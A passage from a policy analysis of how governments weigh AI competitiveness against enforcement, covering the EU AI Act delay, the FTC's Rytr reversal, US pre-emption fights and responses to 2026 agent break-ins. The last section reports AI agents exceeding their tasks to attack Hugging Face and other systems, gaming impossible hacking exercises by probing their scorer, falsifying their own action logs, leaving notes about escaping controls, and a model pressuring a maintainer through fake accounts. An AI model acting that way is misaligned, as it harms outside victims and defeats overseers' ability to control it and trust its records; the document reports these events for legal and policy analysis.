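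This is a good argument for some delay, especially given evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment, but a weaker one for delaying the duties for every company. The EU could have postponed them for small firms and applied them to large ones, which have had since 2024 to prepare. The delay also penalises companies that spent money to meet the first deadline, and may encourage others to wait for the next postponement.

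Critics of heavy regulation are not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. If that is right, the EU has given up some protection without doing much for its companies' long-run competitiveness.

### How far the AI Act covers agents

The postponement matters less for agent misconduct than it might seem, because the high-risk duties never fit agents closely. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that they are high-risk only if they fall into one of the two categories above. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, but one that writes software would not qualify merely because it might break into a server.

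The classification depends largely on the provider's intended use, which is hard to determine for an agent that can do many things. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a provider of a general-purpose system would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms to avoid the high-risk classification. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

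Gardhouse and colleagues trace the poor fit to what they call artifact-centric regulation. The Act attaches duties to a model or a system and assumes that its risks stay reasonably stable once it is on the market. But an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings. The same agent is much more dangerous with a company's passwords than with read-only access to a calendar, and a user can grant that access without altering the software.

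California and New York impose duties on large developers instead of classifying each product by its use. This avoids many disputes about a product's intended purpose, but it may not cover a capable agent from a small company.

#### Divided responsibility

Typically, one company trains an agent's model, another builds the agent around it, and a third puts the agent to work. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the company that trains the model knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the company that puts the agent to work knows the use but perhaps not the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when the parts interact, so perhaps nobody knew about them in advance.

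The AI Act gives each company its own duties, but these can leave gaps. The provider of a high-risk agent must design it so that people can oversee it, and may specify oversight measures for the customer to carry out. The customer must assign competent people to oversee the agent and follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for the customer to put complex oversight measures in place. Providers must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system, but establishing that link may take a long time if the evidence is spread across several companies.

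#### Rules for the underlying model

The Act's most useful rules for severe misconduct apply to the model inside the agent. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect the European market or society. The code of practice lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that all these providers must consider. It also requires them to test models with the tools an agent would use, not just on single questions.

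The omnibus did not postpone these duties, so the delay weakens protection against an agent that unfairly rejects a loan or job application more than against one that hacks. The model rules are still rather loose, because the code lets companies choose measures they consider appropriate and gives little detail on how to stop an agent that is already acting.

### What the EU's AI Office can now do

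The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce risks, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

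The omnibus made the AI Office, with some exceptions, the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. OpenAI's own agents therefore come under the office. If a Spanish start-up builds an agent on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. The office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

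For the systems it supervises, the office may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order companies to keep evidence. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. If a national authority asks the office to act, the office has four months to say whether it will. In the same law, the EU postponed duties and strengthened the body that will enforce them, and a government that wanted to be lenient would have had little reason to strengthen that body.

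The office needs staff to use these powers. It has 145, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

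Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put its base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The office also has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power that serious testing requires. If its enforcement is weak, the reason could easily be a lack of staff and computing power.

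The office had started using its powers by November, when the Commission was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### South Korea suspends its fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which covers areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies must also label AI-generated content, manage the risks of high-impact systems and take safety measures for the most powerful models.

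The Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for companies that fail to notify users or that defy an order to stop or correct a violation. Foreign companies large enough to need a local representative can also be fined up to that amount if they have not appointed one. The Ministry of Science and ICT said it would impose no fines for at least a year, to give companies time to prepare, and would investigate only in exceptional cases.

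The duties themselves stayed in force, as did the country's data protection law, which carries much larger fines. A $20,000 penalty would have little effect on a major AI company anyway. The limit on investigations may matter more, because without them the ministry might never learn that a company had broken the rules.

The EU's rules for AI models also imposed duties without fines in their first year. The EU set an end date for this period in its 2024 statute, while South Korea left the length of its grace period to a ministry that also promotes the industry. A ministry can extend such a period without asking parliament, which gives it more room to be lenient.

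### Japan leaves out penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains no fines. Most of it took effect that June and the rest in September. Companies must try to use AI responsibly and cooperate with government policy. If AI violates people's rights, the government can study what happened and offer the companies guidance or advice, but the Act gives it no power to order them to change.

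Japanese officials argued that existing laws and voluntary guidelines could deal with most harms, and that heavy new duties might hold back a country that already lagged in AI investment and use. The statute lists greater international competitiveness among its basic principles. The government has said it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

Japan's criminal code, its law against unauthorised computer access and its data protection rules still apply to companies that use agents. Unlike the copyright exemption, the Promotion Act removed no existing protection. It amounts to tolerance only if officials knowingly leave a harmful gap in existing law.

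### India and Britain rely on guidance

India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, advise against a separate AI law for now. They describe existing laws on information technology, data protection and crime as sufficient for most present risks, and recommend voluntary commitments and new advisory bodies. One of their principles is "innovation over restraint". However, India did bind companies over a more specific harm in February 2026, when it required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video.

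In its 2022 strategy, Britain told existing regulators to supervise the use of AI with a light touch and left the development of powerful models alone. The government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that it had not delivered them a year later.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. In the meantime, Britain's hacking and data protection laws still applied, and the AI Security Institute tested models with the developers' cooperation.

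Britain has a practical reason to be cautious about strict AI rules. Ritchie and colleagues observe that it lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's market power. A developer could more easily withhold a product from Britain than from the whole EU, so British ministers may expect strict rules to do more harm in Britain than in the EU.

### The delays against the five tests

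These laws mainly protect people at home, which counts against the competitiveness explanation because the third test predicts more leniency when the victims are abroad. The EU's delay, for example, hurts Europeans whom AI systems wrongly reject for jobs. Officials may have thought the domestic harm too small or too uncertain to outweigh the expected loss to industry.

There is little sign of favouritism by nationality. American and Chinese suppliers also benefit from the EU's delay, and South Korea suspended a fine aimed at foreign companies. The EU postponed duties that many European firms would have faced, but started applying its model rules, which mostly affect American developers, on time. This resembles favouritism, but the model rules already had a finished code of practice and also cover France's Mistral.

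Governments' stated reasons support the explanation more strongly, especially in Japan, where competitiveness appears in the statute itself. Britain's reported wish to align with the United States fits the fourth test, though it could reflect diplomacy as much as economic rivalry. The timing of the EU's delay is harder to interpret, because the Commission proposed it in November 2025, after the United States had loosened its AI policy but also after the standards bodies had missed their second deadline.

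The fifth test fits best. After a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, the EU banned sexual deepfakes in the same regulation that postponed the high-risk duties. The people in those images were easy to identify and had public sympathy. People whom a hiring or lending system treats unfairly may never learn of it, which makes them much harder to organise.

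## Dropped cases and blocked enforcers

Postponed duties and missing penalties spare a whole industry, but a national AI strategy can also benefit a single company whose case is already closed. In December 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, a small seller of AI writing tools, after the White House told the agency to look for past decisions that held back AI. Rytr's product was not an agent, but few cases show so openly how a national strategy can change enforcement against a specific company.

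### The Rytr case

Rytr sold access to more than 40 writing tools, including one that wrote detailed customer reviews from a few keywords or a product title. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews often contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

The agency relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers, and that it was unfair to offer a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any service for generating reviews. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer group, commented that fake reviews persist because those responsible, including platforms that tolerate them, face so few consequences.

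The commissioners split 3–2 on Rytr, although they had voted unanimously for the other four cases announced that day. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected mainly on legal grounds. A company can be liable for supplying the means of deception if its product is inherently deceptive, if it writes misleading material for others to repeat, or if it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to deceive. Rytr's tool could also help an honest customer draft an honest review, and the complaint did not identify a single published false review. Ferguson argued that the agency's theory would also make the makers of pencils and word processors liable.

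He added that it was too early to regulate AI aggressively and that the case threatened free speech. The other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), warned against using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject.

#### The instruction and the reversal

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under President Biden, to ensure that none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It also called for a review of the agency's final orders and told the agency to seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. More than a dozen orders were open to review, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025).

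By then Ferguson was the agency's chairman, and President Trump had removed its two Democratic commissioners. The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, set the Rytr order aside on 22 December. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

#### Law, competitiveness or both?

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* begins with the race for "global dominance" in AI, but most of it repeats the legal argument of the two dissents. The commissioners reasoned that because the complaint had not described a violation, the order against Rytr protected nobody, so any burden on innovation was undue. They did not try to measure that burden, which was unlikely to have been large because the order barred one small company from selling one kind of tool.

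Ferguson's legal view was probably sincere, because he set it out ten months before the plan existed, when he was in the minority and had no instruction to follow. His economic argument was that America had prospered by tolerating new industries. He did not mention China or any other rival, so his dissent is closer to the general case for restraint than to the argument about competing with other countries.

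Rytr had some reason to suspect fraud, because a subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews has almost certainly not tried tens of thousands of products. The commissioners replied that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew of any misuse, or even that anybody had posted the reviews. That is a fair criticism of the complaint but a weaker reason to cancel a settlement that the company had already accepted, because a commission more worried about fake reviews could have looked for the missing evidence.

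The legal view explains why the agency chose Rytr, and the plan helps explain why it reopened a closed case. Ferguson might have reopened it without the plan, since agencies often change course after an election. The reversal supports the first of the five predictions, that officials cite competitiveness when they hold back, but it does not show that competitiveness changed the result.

#### The cases the agency kept

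Rytr would be misleading on its own, because the FTC went on pursuing other companies over AI. Its FTC press releases, along with summaries by the law firms Benesch (2025) and DLA Piper (2026), include these cases:

| Company | What the FTC objected to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Claims that its chatbot could replace a lawyer | $193,000 payment and limits on its claims |
| accessiBe | Claims about software for making websites accessible | $1 million payment |
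| Workado | Claims about how accurately it detected AI-written text | Must have evidence for such claims |
| Click Profit | Baseless promises of passive income | FTC action in 2025 |
| Growth Cave | Claims about its "AI software" | Resolved by early 2026 |
| Air AI | Misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses | Ban on marketing business opportunities |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Selling a tool that supposedly listened to consumers' conversations | $930,000 payment in total |
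| Rytr | Selling a tool that could write false reviews | Order cancelled |

Ferguson supported the DoNotPay case on the same day he dissented in Rytr. The FTC punishes companies that lie about their own AI but is reluctant to punish those whose AI helps others lie. The Cox case fits this distinction. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that the two smaller firms had supplied Cox with misleading sales material, so the FTC could accuse them of providing the means of deception in the traditional sense. DLA Piper counts 13 cases about exaggerated AI claims since 2024.

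This kind of enforcement also suits industrial policy. Ferguson told Congress in April 2026 that such cases encourage growth in the AI market by removing companies that undermine innovation through deception. Customers who trust AI products will buy more of them, so L, the competitive loss from enforcement, may be negative for some offences.

The table shows that AI firms have no general immunity. But none of the companies in it develops leading models, so it offers very little evidence of how the agency treats a company that matters to the race with China. The agency's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better guide.

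Ferguson's position is also awkward for those developers. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that in September 2026 Ferguson criticised people who talk about agents as if they were human, because such language shields the companies responsible. He regards an agent as a tool following someone's instructions. In the Rytr case, that view protected the tool's maker because customers decided how to use it. It would not protect a developer that runs its own agents, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because the maker and the user are then the same company.

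### Stopping the states

Cancelling a federal order leaves state enforcers free to act, but pre-emption does not, because it uses national law or action to stop states or provinces from applying their own rules. The Trump administration has pursued pre-emption in several ways.

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but a president cannot override one alone. The executive order on state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025 therefore does not repeal any of those laws, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) points out. Instead, it directs federal agencies to pressure the states. The attorney general had to create a task force to sue them, and did so in January 2026. The Commerce Department had to list burdensome state laws and set conditions that could cost those states some of their remaining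 federal broadband money. The president also asked his advisers to draft a national law.

The White House (2025) told officials to look in particular for state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and for disclosure duties that violate the Constitution. The disclosure duties matter more for agent misconduct, because outsiders often learn of an intrusion only if the developer reports it. California's law on advanced AI, for example, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, though it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

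#### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to manage the risk that AI systems discriminate in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month, in the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

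The suit had an effect without any ruling on the merits. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps to decide on a job or loan, and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until the end of the decade, companies will usually get a chance to fix violations before paying a penalty.

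Businesses had opposed the law since 2024 and Colorado had already delayed it, so federal pressure alone does not explain this retreat. The federal campaign also continued after the state had repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which Colorado's law would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal rules.

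Officials gave mixed reasons. Ferguson said that the policy statement would advance America's global dominance in AI. But when the Justice Department joined the Colorado suit, a senior official complained mainly of "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). An administration that disliked DEI rules would have had reason to attack Colorado's law even without competition from China.

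Minnesota's case fits the competitiveness explanation even less well. The state banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting it in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It is hard to see what advantage over China the United States would gain from such images. The law raises real free-speech questions, but the department has now backed the same well-connected company twice, which also raises the suspicion of capture.

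In September the court refused to suspend Minnesota's law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) explains that xAI had waited almost three months before suing and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company appealed. The judge left open whether the ban violates free speech, so the decision will not protect other states' laws from similar challenges.

#### Congress

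Congress could settle the matter with a statute but has repeatedly declined to. In 2025 House Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opponents included Republican governors, who cited child safety and states' rights.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws. It proposed that states not regulate AI development or penalise developers when other people misuse their models. The proposal on misuse resembles Ferguson's argument about Rytr. States could still apply general laws, such as those against fraud, to AI companies under the framework.

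Later drafts offered more in return for pre-emption. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), although a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, by September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, Congress had passed none of these proposals by late October.

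There is a good argument for a single national rule, because complying with fifty sets of duties costs a small company far more, relative to its size, than it costs Google, and one state's mistakes can affect products everywhere. Pre-emption amounts to tolerating misconduct only if the federal government removes the states' rules and puts little in their place. The Senate draft would mostly change who enforces the rules, and might make them stricter. The ten-year ban would have removed state enforcement without any federal substitute.

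The effect of a pre-emption law on agent misconduct cases depends largely on whether it overrides general statutes as well as AI-specific rules. California's claims against OpenAI do not depend on an AI law, so they would probably survive if Congress overrode only AI-specific rules. According to Addicting Info, the Justice Department has ruled out making AI policy through criminal cases, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs are the main enforcers for now. If Congress restricted them too, some misconduct might have no effective enforcer.

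### Britain's growth duty

British ministers have asked regulators to consider growth without telling them to revisit particular cases. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many regulators to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth in their work. The government extended this duty to Ofcom, the communications regulator, in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority has had a secondary objective of supporting growth and international competitiveness since 2023, and a 2025 law requires the data protection regulator to consider innovation and competition.

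Ministers can also apply pressure through appointments. The government wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to do more for growth, and in January 2025 it replaced the authority's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business.

A duty to consider growth is weaker than an instruction to cancel burdensome orders, and under the government's guidance it does not excuse companies from complying with the law. Its effect is also harder to observe, because a British regulator that decides not to open an investigation may never have to explain why, whereas the FTC had to publish its reasons for dropping the Rytr order. A lack of visible leniency in Britain is therefore only modest evidence that regulators there are strict.

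The regulators' public position, however, gives AI companies little reason to expect leniency. On 30 October 2026 the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from the DRCF, the forum through which the four cooperate, explains that the statement covers how existing law applies to these agents. If the regulators had wanted to go easy on agents, they could have called the law unclear and waited for Parliament. But publishing a statement is easy, and the harder test will be the first large case against a company from which ministers want investment.

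Britain's growth policy also does not clearly favour domestic companies. Many of the agents British people use come from American developers, so lenient regulators would help foreign suppliers in the hope of attracting investment and making British businesses more productive.

### China's selective enforcement

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules offer the Chinese public little protection, though they look much stricter than America's. Companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, undergo a security assessment and keep politically forbidden material out of the answers. In Zhang's view, the rules serve largely to coordinate the companies, investors and officials involved, and to signal that the government wants the industry to grow. Lenient enforcement may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but Zhang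 warns that it could also leave regulators too slow to prevent a serious accident.

Some court decisions fit this account. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI service had infringed copyright by generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and prevent further infringing images, but refused to make it delete the character from its training data. The victim was a foreign rights holder's local licensee, and the remedy was mild. But one small case is not enough to show that courts favour the industry, especially as the defendant had bought the image generator from another company.

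The enforcement of content rules is strong evidence against a general policy of leniency. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the internet regulator reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including agents, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Most of these products were probably minor, and the total does not measure how severe the penalties were. Still, a government that cared only about its companies' competitiveness would not have run such a campaign.

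A narrower version of Zhang's argument is consistent with this evidence. Chinese regulators are strict when AI threatens political control or causes a public scandal, and may be more relaxed when the injury is private or commercial. Even that tolerance can end suddenly. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws over several years, although Didi was one of the country's most successful technology firms.

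Disputes over agents are now testing where this line falls. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, introduced a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps for the user. WeChat and several other services restricted it, and ByteDance withdrew some of its functions, so the companies handled much of the dispute themselves. In 2026 China issued rules on agents that give regulators a clearer basis to intervene. Zhang's account will look stronger if regulators penalise developers whose agents produce forbidden political content but leave the affected companies to deal with unauthorised access. Heavy penalties for a leading Chinese developer whose agents broke into another company's systems would count against it.

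## The agent break-ins of 2026 and who responded

American officials faced such a case in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Unlike Rytr, OpenAI matters to the race with China, so the official response is the best evidence so far of how the United States treats serious misconduct by a leading domestic developer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

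To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on exercises in which each had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

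The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on their exercises. Many of the exercises were impossible because the flaw the agents were supposed to exploit turned out not to be exploitable. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, and assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

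Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some successful falsification, always on a small scale. A prosecutor would therefore have to check a developer's logs before relying on them.

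The inquiry was independent but limited. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they report that it removed nothing important beyond what they flagged. They did not examine earlier incidents or how OpenAI handled this one.

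OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It later dismissed three safety employees, including its contact for METR and Redwood. The company accused the employees of mishandling sensitive information (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Whether or not the accusation is true, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about helping outside investigators.

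### Other incidents

AI agents had targeted others before Hugging Face, and more cases became public afterward. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several of OpenAI's other cases from the state's complaint. Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

| Who ran the agents | Whose systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a repository of software packages | An attack in May 2026 |
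| OpenAI | The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and DseWiki, a German site | Cases that California lists as earlier than the July attack |
| OpenAI | Australian government websites | Agents took data |
| OpenAI | US government websites | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI | Its own internal systems | Agents gained administrator access, including to the store of passwords and keys |
| Anthropic | Three companies | Models broke into their systems |
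| Google | Three companies | A Gemini model entered their systems during a security test |
| UK AI Security Institute | A real software project | An Anthropic model submitted malicious code |

By 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball. That figure includes cases in which agents may only have slowed a website down, so it is not a count of break-ins. OpenAI also told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses, so the victims include individuals as well as companies.

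*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's model apparently treated the three companies as part of the exercise. That would be more innocent than what happened at Hugging Face, where agents recognised that they were no longer doing their assigned task.

The British case is awkward for a different reason. A government body, the AI Security Institute, was running the agent itself in July, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute reported in October that the model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, and that no harm resulted. Britain had no domestic developer to protect, but it would have had to investigate its own testers. A government that runs such tests may also find it harder to treat a company's accident as a crime.

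### Who responded, and how

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). State attorneys general made the first formal demands. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls.

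Alabama went further on its own, issuing a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had broken consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) names the company's chief executive as well as the company.

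California then issued its own subpoena, as did Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Members of a U.S. Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman asking for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

The table gives the date on which each response was announced or first reported.

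| Date in 2026 | Who | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | White House | Monitored the incident | Statement |
| 4 August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve its records | Legal notice |
| 24 August | Alabama | Opened an investigation | Investigation |
| 13 September | President Trump | Played down the need for checks on AI, citing China | Statement |
| By 21 September | European Commission | Sent AI developers formal requests for information | Investigation |
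| September | FTC chairman | Warned against talking about agents as if they were human | Statement |
| Late September | White House and AI developers | Agreed a nonbinding safety framework | Voluntary commitment |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Sued OpenAI | Private lawsuit |
| 30 September | FTC | Confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Investigation |
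| 1 October | California | Announced a subpoena | Investigation |
| 2 November | Delaware | Subpoena reported | Investigation |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI | Public lawsuit |

The table lists no penalties, and by early December 2026 no fine, settlement or criminal charge over any of these incidents had become public. That is weak evidence of leniency, because less than five months had passed and investigations of large companies often take years. It is more telling that U.S. states were demanding documents while the president was arguing against new controls.

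#### The president's argument

Trump had already postponed an executive order on AI in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, Dang and Quaggin reported in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*. The break-ins did not change his mind. In August he was resisting efforts in Congress to impose new controls, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026).

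Trump made his clearest statement on 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He also suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks.

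Later that month his administration and leading developers agreed on the framework in the table, under which companies promised stronger internal oversight and independent audits. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, circulated the first version, according to Duball. The promises may help, but they are not legally enforceable and do not address what the agents had already done.

### Why hacking charges are difficult

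A prosecutor charging OpenAI under the CFAA would have to prove intent by someone at the company. The offence of taking information from a computer requires intentional, unauthorised entry. A separate offence covers damage that an intruder causes recklessly, but the entry must still be intentional. Neither offence fits well if a company is merely careless about where its software might go.

#### The employee comparison

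Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that senators replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident. According to Johnson, Ohm said the result would read like an indictment that contained "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The comparison to employees is powerful because American federal courts generally hold a company criminally liable if an employee commits a crime on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If 700 employees had attacked Hugging Face to improve their test scores, prosecutors could have used the employees' intentions to prove the company's intent.

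But the comparison fails legally, because replacing the agent with an employee adds the one missing element, a human with guilty intent. An agent's written reasoning may look like intent, but no American court has yet treated it as the intent of the company that runs the agent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit described an AI assistant as a tool, not a person. If OpenAI's agents are also tools, it is easier to argue that OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face's computers, since no customer had sent the agents there. It would still be unclear whether OpenAI meant to do it.

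Ohm's comparison therefore works better as an argument for changing the law than as a prediction of how a trial would go. It shows that the law gives companies a bad incentive, because moving work from staff to agents also reduces their risk of criminal liability.

#### Bailey's doubts

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not look to a CFAA charge under the current law, also doubts that amending it would help. He told Johnson that such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Bailey helped develop the department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers, so he has experience with a hacking law that is too broad.

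A rule that made people criminals whenever their software entered a computer by mistake would catch a student with a faulty script as well as OpenAI. A rule for AI agents alone would avoid this, but lawmakers would have to define an agent and keep the definition current. Congress could also require proof of recklessness and serious harm, which would protect the student without mentioning AI. Bailey's objection is a good reason to draft a new offence carefully, but it does not show that one is impossible.

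#### What repeated incidents change

Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead surprise, and each new incident strengthens that argument. But a hacking charge requires something close to knowledge of the break-in itself. OpenAI may have known that its agents could break into other systems, or even that a particular test was likely to end that way, without knowing that a break-in was happening.

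The doctrine of wilful blindness could narrow this gap. American courts treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that stopped monitoring its agents after several break-ins to avoid learning of the next one might meet that test, but poor monitoring alone would not.

The evidence about OpenAI looks more like the second situation. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. That account helps OpenAI defend against a hacking charge but weakens its position in almost any other kind of case. LASST points out that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, but an innocent explanation is that those filters would spoil a test of hacking ability.

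Agents attacked RubyGems two months before Hugging Face, but the RubyGems attack came to light only after July. If OpenAI had not noticed it earlier either, the attack proves little about what the company knew when it launched the July tests. A similar break-in in 2027 would be much easier to prosecute, because the developer could hardly deny having read about the earlier ones.

### California's lawsuit

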